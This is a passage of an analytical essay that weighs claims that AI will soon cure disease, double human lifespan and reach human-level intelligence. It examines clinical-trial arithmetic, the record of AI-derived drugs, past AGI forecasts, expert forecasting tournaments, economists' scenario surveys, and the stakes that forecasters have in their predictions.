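Fifty years' worth of finished treatments could reach patients within ten years only if trials took about five years on average. For the treatments to arrive within five years, trials would have to take no time. Amodei's forecast is easier to defend if "progress" means discoveries. But he promised investors that diseases would disappear, and if trials take as long as they do today, the treatments would have to enter them by about spring 2029 for him to keep that promise.

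The calculation also assumes that researchers can run ten times as many trials and find the money and patients for them. OpenAI reports that 7.9% of drugs entering phase 1 eventually reach the market. Without extra trials, a tenfold increase in output would require 79% of them to do so.

### Better tools and costlier drugs

The history of drug development is another reason to doubt that faster discovery will automatically produce more medicines. Since 1950, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold. Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. Eroom is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. Under Eroom's law, the cost of each new drug doubles about every nine years. OpenAI puts the current cost at about $2.6 billion.

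Discovery tools improved over the same period. According to OpenAI, chemists became 800 times better at producing large sets of molecules to test, and DNA sequencing improved a billion-fold. If cheaper and faster discovery were enough, drugs should have become cheaper.

OpenAI blames specialisation. As knowledge grows, scientists spend longer in training and understand less of neighbouring fields, and AI could help by working across all of them. This may be part of the explanation, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in it because it sells such an AI. Scannell and his colleagues also pointed to competition and regulation. A new drug has to be better than all the good, cheap drugs that already exist, and regulators have become more cautious after each safety scandal. They also thought that companies had relied too much on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, which poorly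 predicts what will help a patient.

If they are right, AI would help most by better predicting which drug candidates will work in people. Some evidence suggests that understanding the causes of a disease improves these predictions. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Eric Minikel and colleagues found that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval if human genetics linked its target to the disease. An AI that could identify causes as reliably for diseases with no clear genetic link would be far more useful than one that only designed molecules faster.

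Regulators add little to the delay once the trials are over. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now takes 9.9 months to review a drug, down from 26.6 months in 1992, so abolishing the review would save less than a year. The rules about what a trial must prove probably add much more time, and Amodei wants to relax them for treatments with large benefits. Teslo would prefer to run more small, early-stage trials in people, and to run them faster. This would also give AI developers more of the human data they lack.

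### How AI-derived drugs have done

By late 2023, companies specialising in AI and their partners had brought 75 molecules into clinical trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) analysed the molecules whose trials had finished. The table compares their results with the industry's record from 2011 to 2020, calculated by the trade group BIO.

| Stage | All drugs that passed | AI-derived molecules that passed |
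|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Phase 3 | 58% | none had finished |
| Regulators' review | 91% | none had got this far |

Multiplying the industry's four rates gives the 7.9% that OpenAI quotes. If AI-derived drugs kept their higher rates in the first two phases and matched the average afterwards, about 18% would reach the market. About 14 of the 75 molecules would then be approved, compared with 6 at the ordinary rate.

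The phase 1 result is encouraging, but phase 1 mostly tests safety. Many of the molecules also acted on proteins that other drugs had already targeted, so their developers had some idea of the risks. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the biology was right, and ten drugs are too few to judge, since four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%.

"AI-discovered" can mean several things, as some of the best-known cases show.

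| Drug | What the software did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib, for COVID-19 | Suggested a new use for an existing arthritis drug | US approval for this use in 2022 |
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Helped chemists to design a molecule for a known target, largely by calculating the physics of binding | Takeda reported success in phase 3 in December 2025 |
| Rentosertib, for lung scarring | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Promising phase 2a trial |
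| REC-994, for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels | Matched an existing compound to the disease by analysing images of cells | Recursion stopped work on it in 2025, when early signs of benefit did not last |
| DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder | Designed a molecule for a known type of target | Its developers stopped after phase 1 |

Rentosertib is the best test of whether AI can both find a disease's cause and design a treatment. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein TNIK as the target and to design a molecule that blocks it. OpenAI reports that this took 18 months and that the drug reached phase 1 within 30 months. If discovery usually takes five years, that is about twice as fast as usual.

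Insilico's trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, and side effects were only somewhat more common with the drug. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. That volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest single daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

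Any improvement is striking in a disease that usually gets steadily worse. But the groups were so small that the 95% confidence intervals for the two averages overlap, from 11 to 186 millilitres with the drug and from −116 to 76 without it. A longer and much larger trial could easily find a smaller benefit or none.

Transformer reported that, as of August 2026, no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market. NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* gave much the same account in November. Zasocitinib could change this, though people would argue about whether the mainly physics-based software behind it counts as AI. Baricitinib arguably already counts as an AI-discovered drug, if suggesting a new use for an old drug is a discovery. Transformer also criticises people who credited AI with Moderna's cancer vaccine. The vaccine's developers did use machine learning, but it entered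 trials in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

The lack of an approved AI-designed drug is weaker evidence against AI than critics sometimes suggest. A molecule that entered phase 1 in 2022 would normally not reach patients until about 2030, even if everything went well. The systems that designed today's drug candidates are also far weaker than current ones. For the same reasons, the record can't yet support the optimists either. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, Kalinic reports that Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said his company had tested about 50 AI companies on roughly 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a working drug on its own. This is evidence about the tools Vertex tried, but "on its own" is a high standard because people and software normally design drugs together.

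### Predictions of an end to disease

Hassabis relies more on AlphaFold than Amodei does, and less on a general theory of scientific progress. He suggests that AI could similarly cut drug discovery from a decade to weeks. AI may be able to design a molecule in weeks, but by the arithmetic above, that alone would get it to patients only slightly sooner.

AlphaFold may also be unrepresentative. Dattani and Trefethen, in *Will AI solve medicine?*, discuss an objection by the biologist Claus Wilke. Papers from the 2000s gave the impression that computers had solved several problems in protein design, but scientists are still working on all of them twenty years later. Wilke thinks researchers naturally chose the problems with the most data and the best chance of success, so their successes are weak evidence about the rest of biology.

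Kurzweil argues that medicine is turning into an information technology and will therefore improve exponentially, at a pace similar to computing. He also expects computers to simulate patients well enough to replace much of the testing in people, which would remove the longest delay in the calculation. This is the most radical of the three arguments and has the least evidence behind it, since the best models still have trouble predicting how one unfamiliar cell line differs from another. His later predictions also rely on tiny robots that repair the body from inside, which no existing robot can yet do.

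Stéphane Bancel, the chief executive of Moderna, made one of the few dated predictions about understanding disease. In April 2024 he said that AI would probably help scientists to "understand most diseases" within three to five years, or between spring 2027 and spring 2029, according to Semafor's *Moderna CEO says AI will help scientists understand ‘most diseases’*. He added that anyone who understands a disease will find a way to fix it. The cancer gene KRAS was a counterexample for nearly forty years, because researchers knew that its mutations drove cancer but had no approved drug that targeted it.

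Other heads of drug companies are much more doubtful. Kalinic reports that Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly called Amodei's timetable "not likely" and said that proving a drug works in randomised trials in people was the slowest part. Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren't buying It* explains that Leiden's much-quoted reply, "complete BS", answered a different claim, made to him by an unnamed technology leader, that AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years. These executives know the process well, but they also run companies whose value depends on drugs being hard to develop.

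Amodei predicts that cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more in the compressed century, and notes that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A 95% fall would take about 148 years, so even a full century of progress at the current rate would not be enough. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which AI can't repeat.

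His most ambitious prediction is that human lifespan could double to about 150. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so he considers another doubling "on trend". He repeated the argument at Davos in January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. But as he acknowledges in the essay, much of the earlier gain came from preventing child deaths, and further gains would have to come from slowing ageing.

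Curing diseases one by one would not be enough. In adults, the risk of dying within a year doubles about every eight years of age. If medicine divided that risk by k at every age, people would live longer by roughly

extra years = 8 × log₂ k

If cancer causes one death in five, curing all of it divides the risk by 1.25 and adds about 2.6 years. OpenAI reports that cancer, heart disease, diabetes and other diseases that don't spread between people account for 74% of deaths worldwide. Removing every one of them would add about 15 years. To add 75 years, medicine would have to make the risk of death about 660 times smaller at every age. (This is rough, because the causes of death vary with age.)

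Ageing research would therefore have to produce something very different from a cure for cancer. Amodei mentions turtles that live for 200 years and drugs that make rats live 25% to 50% longer, which suggests that biology sets no fixed limit on lifespan, at least for animals in general. He thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, because without one a trial of an anti-ageing drug could last decades.

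Gains in life expectancy in the longest-lived populations, however, have slowed since 1990, according to *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, 2024). The paper concludes that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can slow ageing itself. Even during the rapid improvements of the twentieth century, life expectancy at birth in the leading countries rose by only about three months a year, while Kurzweil's escape velocity requires a full year.

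A disease can also persist long after a cure exists. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* recounts that Amodei's father died of hepatitis C a few years before drugs arrived that cure around 95% of patients, which is one reason Amodei wants medicine to move faster. Regulators approved the first of those drugs, sofosbuvir, in 2013. Nine years later, the World Health Organization estimated that about 50 million people were still living with the infection, many of them undiagnosed.

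## Why experts disagree, and whose forecasts have held up

Nobody can score the forecasts about cures yet, because hardly any have reached their target dates. Forecasts of human-level AI go back much further, and many of their target dates have passed.

### Forecasts that came due

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky said he had been misquoted. No such machine existed by either date. Simon and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They were right that a computer could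 beat the champion, but IBM's Deep Blue first did so in 1997, about thirty years later than they predicted.

People tend to remember the bold predictions. The computer scientist Donald Michie polled dozens of his colleagues in the early 1970s, and their answers suggest that most did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions made since 1950. They reduced each one to a single date, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Experts often differed by fifty years. In 34 of the 95 cases, the date was 16 to 25 years after the prediction. One common explanation is that a date in that range is soon enough to make the work seem important, but nobody can prove the forecaster wrong during their career.

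They also tested the Maes–Garreau law, a half-serious claim that forecasters choose the latest date that would still let them live to see the event. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If dates were scattered evenly over the sixty years around that death, about 17% would fall there anyway. The law also implies that older people should predict a shorter wait, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives a correlation of only −0.017 between age and predicted waiting time. Hope of living to see the event therefore doesn't seem to explain why people choose dates about twenty years away.

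The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predicted dates look just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, so Kurzweil and Good appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. They accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation.

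| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Although the groups are small, they differ greatly. People may be more likely to work on AGI because they already think it is close, but working on it also gives them reasons to say so. These figures don't show how much each explanation accounts for the differences.

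### Misses in the other direction

Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores predictions that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
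|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One such miss would mean little, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Four misses in the same direction suggest a bias, but they are closer to one large error than to four separate ones because they all come from the same rapid improvement in language models.

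Experts kept underestimating AI progress after ChatGPT. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a median forecast of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. By his count, earlier models had together solved three problems, and GPT-5.2 added two. The forecast was clearly too low, but the jump in ability was much smaller than the percentages suggest.

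The next spring, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. (Naam's figure of about 4 hours for the same model would already exceed both forecasts.)

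Biologists made a similar mistake about a test in their own field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They predicted when a language model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most thought it would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, a few months after they answered.

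Forecasters made the opposite error when they predicted how much AI would help people in a laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many beginners would finish the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial.

| | Beginners without AI who would finish | Beginners with AI who would finish |
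|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 95% interval for the AI group is wide, from about 1% to 13%, because so few people finished, but even the superforecasters' prediction of 16% is above it. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it is to learn.

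The 2022 tournament's forecasters were also too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, not the 600,000 the median expert had expected. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that recent forecasters have underestimated progress in software and overestimated it in physical technology.

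### What a good score is worth

Accuracy on short-range questions does not settle whose forecast of human-level AI to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with views about long-term risks, so the best short-range forecasters did not favour any particular view. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

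Armstrong and Sotala give a reason to expect this. People become good at prediction when they face many similar cases and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts benchmark scores learns the result within months and can adjust. Human-level AI will arrive once, if at all, and a forecaster who is wrong about it may not find out for decades.

A forecaster can also build a good record by always making the same kind of guess. Someone who always predicted the fastest progress would have done very well on mathematics and programming tests and very badly on the laboratory trial. To turn a benchmark forecast into a date for human-level AI, a forecaster must judge how much the benchmark leaves out, and the trial suggests experts in the relevant field can be bad at this.

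A good record of forecasting AI benchmark scores is even weaker evidence that someone can forecast cures. A forecaster could have predicted every score since 2022 without knowing how often drugs fail in people or how long trials take. Drug developers' forecasts would be more natural to test, but the best-known forecasts of an end to disease come from people who build AI.

### Words and trend lines

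The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and over 100 experts helped write, shows how widely experts disagree. Bengio and his colleagues thought that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. That range is so wide that almost every informed forecaster could accept it.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel compares AGI with professionals at the 90th percentile and allows it to cost up to five times as much, while HLMI has to be cheaper than a person. A footnote in the institute's post gives a different standard for the same set of dates, under which AI must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

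Agreeing on a definition of AGI would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Even one person's forecast can span decades. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the panel's median expert gives a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. No observation can prove a definition wrong, but if two forecasters agreed on a test in advance, they would at least find out whether they disagreed about anything besides the definition.

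Experts also disagree about which trend to extend. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. From there, METR's recent doubling time of 89 days gives about 206 hours by February 2027, while its older doubling time of 207 days gives about 41. One more result might not show which trend is right, because these predictions differ fivefold and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 alone covered a 13-fold range. By February 2028 the predictions would differ 25-fold, and even an imprecise measurement should distinguish them.

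Measurements of AI research could settle this sooner. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters with late dates should reconsider if AI systems can complete several-week software projects alone, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The nearest published number is Anthropic's own figure of 26% for August. Conversely, if companies automate most of their research and their models improve no faster, forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion should move their dates later.

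METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters directly about such evidence. In a pilot survey, 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions, and how society would be affected. Eighteen people are far too few to represent expert opinion, but the method makes forecasters commit to how they would interpret a result before they know it.

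### Whether current methods are enough

Extending a trend makes sense only if present methods are enough for AI to surpass people. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress through "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Project managers can often predict how long hard work will take, but nobody knows how to predict when a new insight will come.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks human-level intelligence will require a new idea. He argues that language models will not reach it however large they become, because they learn mainly from text and lack a good model of the physical world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn how the world behaves, largely by observing it, and use this knowledge to plan.

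One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each fragment of text, the chance that an answer of n fragments contains no mistake is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model makes an error in one of every thousand fragments of text on average, an answer of 5,000 fragments would be free of mistakes less than 1% of the time. But a mistake ruins the answer only if the model doesn't recover from it. Reasoning models often abandon a failed approach and try another, which is one reason they can now finish tasks that take people many hours.

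He also estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much data as the text used to train the large models of 2024. Critics reply that much of what people see is repetitive, that children born blind develop normal intelligence, and that developers now train models on images and video too.

LeCun has a poor record of predicting specific limits on AI. In a January 2022 interview, he said text could not teach a machine, for example, that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. This shows that they can learn more physics from text than he expected, though answering these questions is still far from being able to do physical tasks such as clearing a table.

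Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases like their training data but fail unpredictably on others, and that they need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. He published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't handle unfamiliar problems. His warnings about reliability have held up better, since OpenAI's agents still fail at many of the tasks its researchers give them.

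The two sides may also be converging without admitting it. Today's best systems run programs, search databases and use software to check proofs, so they combine a neural network with explicit rules. Marcus can say he recommended this all along, while his opponents can point out that the language model still controls what the system does.

Marcus has at least stated what would count against him. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that by the end of 2029 AI would manage no more than two of five tasks:

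- follow a film well enough to explain what is happening and why
- do the same for a novel
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify

Musk never took the bet. Cooking looks the hardest of the five for current systems. A suitable test of LeCun's view might be whether a system built around a language model can learn to drive in about twenty hours of practice, as he often says a teenager can. People who expect AGI from current methods should change their minds if scores on unfamiliar tasks stay flat for two years while spending on training keeps growing, or if a system built on LeCun's principles does better with far less computing power.

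### How quickly the world can change

Experts can accept the benchmark results and still expect little to change soon. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) class AI with electricity and the internet. They accept that AI may transform society but reject the view of it as a separate, superintelligent species. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to rebuild their factories around the new source of power.

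Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, describes how AI is adopted in stages. Researchers invent a method, such as language models, and companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Individuals then begin to use the products, and much later people and organisations adapt to them. A benchmark measures the method, so a high score doesn't show that a product is useful or that anyone has changed how they work.

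Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI was already spreading quickly, even in supposedly cautious professions such as medicine and law. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, makes many of the same points with another year of evidence. It also suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if so, that doesn't affect whether the thesis is correct.

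A better objection is that AI companies can use a new model in their own research the day they finish it, however long hospitals and law firms take to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI also needs feedback from real-world use to improve, so the pace of that use limits how fast it improves. Self-driving cars, which needed years of cautious use on real roads, fit this view well, but mathematics doesn't, because a model can practise on problems without any customers.

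Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* against changing one's whole outlook because of a single product, as some people did when GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025. This is sensible, but they also say that each of the opposing worldviews can seem obviously true to those who hold it, so people on both sides should say which set of results would count against their view.

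In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it. The table gives the economists' median forecasts for the United States in 2030.

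| | Recent value | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| Electricity used by AI | 1% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |

If AI reaches the rapid scenario and productivity still grows at 2% a year, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about friction. If productivity growth rises well above 3%, both they and the economists will have been too cautious.

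### Disagreement about effects

The same survey tested how much of the disagreement about the economy comes from disagreement about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the study, reports that economists gave a 61% chance to the moderate and rapid scenarios together, while AI experts gave 62% and superforecasters 55%. On average, then, the groups agree closely about capabilities. Yet even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the economy to grow by only 3.5% a year by 2050, whereas some researchers have discussed growth of 30%.

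Karger and colleagues then divided the spread of the forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between scenario averages

Disagreement about which AI scenario is coming accounted for just 5.2% of the variance in economists' forecasts, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Nearly all the rest came from different beliefs about what would happen to the economy within the same scenario. For the rapid scenario, economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7% a year.

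The 5.2% figure probably understates how much disagreement about capabilities matters. The scenarios stop in 2030, while the economic forecasts run to 2050. Two people who both expect slow progress until 2030 may disagree completely about the following twenty years, and the calculation counts that as disagreement about economic effects. The finding also concerns growth and jobs, whereas disputes about when AI will surpass human intelligence are entirely about capabilities.

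### From proofs to cells

For medicine, much depends on whether AI's gains in mathematics and programming carry over to biology. Developers can train a model on a million attempted proofs because a computer can check each one cheaply, but the DNA to test a million proteins would cost about $300 million at McCarty's prices.

Laboratory results would also contain errors, whereas a program that checks formal proofs makes almost none. Suppose that one in a hundred of a model's proposed drugs works in cells, and that the laboratory test passes all of those but also 10% of the drugs that don't work. Out of 1,000 proposals, 10 good ones and 99 bad ones would pass, so about nine in ten rewards would go to wrong answers. A second, independent test would reduce that to about half, at extra cost.

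Optimists have two good replies. First, general reasoning skills may transfer to biology even if the training rewards come from other fields. OpenAI's o1 and o3 owe much of their ability to training on problems with checkable answers, and they did well against physicians on diagnosis and against virologists on practical questions. Second, biologists can create more tasks whose results can be checked quickly, as Ginkgo did with a glowing protein. Nobody has built an accurate virtual cell, which would be the ideal checker because it could test a proposed drug in seconds.

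So far the transfer seems strong where the answer depends on reasoning about written information and much weaker where it depends on a fact that nobody has measured. Parry and colleagues' forecasters now expect that 7% of beginners with AI would finish if the laboratory trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. If 25% finished with AI and only 5% without it, people who think a chatbot can't teach laboratory skills should reconsider. Optimists should reconsider if Biohub's enormous new datasets arrive and models still can't beat simple formulas at predicting the effects of switching off a gene that nobody has switched off before.

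### Who gains from a forecast

Altman and Amodei sell AI and need investors to believe in its future. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert on its panel expects significantly less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* suggests that the AI experts in Karger's survey were partly talking their own book, which in finance means promoting what one already owns. Those experts expected labour productivity to grow 5% a year by 2050 in the rapid scenario, while the economists expected 4%.

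But this group included almost as many policy specialists as industry employees, and its probabilities for the scenarios were close to the economists'. The institute's panel also shows no systematic differences between industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Self-interest may explain some of what chief executives say in public, but it doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement among experts.

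The critics have something at stake too. LeCun left Meta in 2025 to found a company based on the approach he recommends, so he gains if investors lose confidence in language models. Marcus has built much of his reputation on doubting deep learning. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024) and are turning their essay on normal technology into another book. The drug company executives who dismissed talk of quick cures would have to explain their mistake to shareholders if they were wrong.

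When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. Money is a poor explanation for his views. He is now famous for *AI 2027*, which gives him a reason to defend its scenario, but he has published his changes of mind, including a move to later dates within a year of its release.

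Funding can also influence which questions researchers ask. Open Philanthropy paid for the study by Karger and colleagues. It has long been concerned about AI risk, and it employed Cotra when she wrote her report on biological anchors. The study's results gave little support to people who expect an economic explosion, which is some evidence that the funding did not determine the results. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This would help, but forecasters could still be swayed by concern for their reputations or by a favourite theory.

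A date, a probability and a test that someone else can score are a better basis for choosing between forecasters than their motives, since nearly everyone who knows enough to forecast well has a stake in the answer. By that standard, Kokotajlo's published probabilities and Marcus's bet are both more useful than Altman's statement that AI is "mostly smarter" than the smartest scientists.
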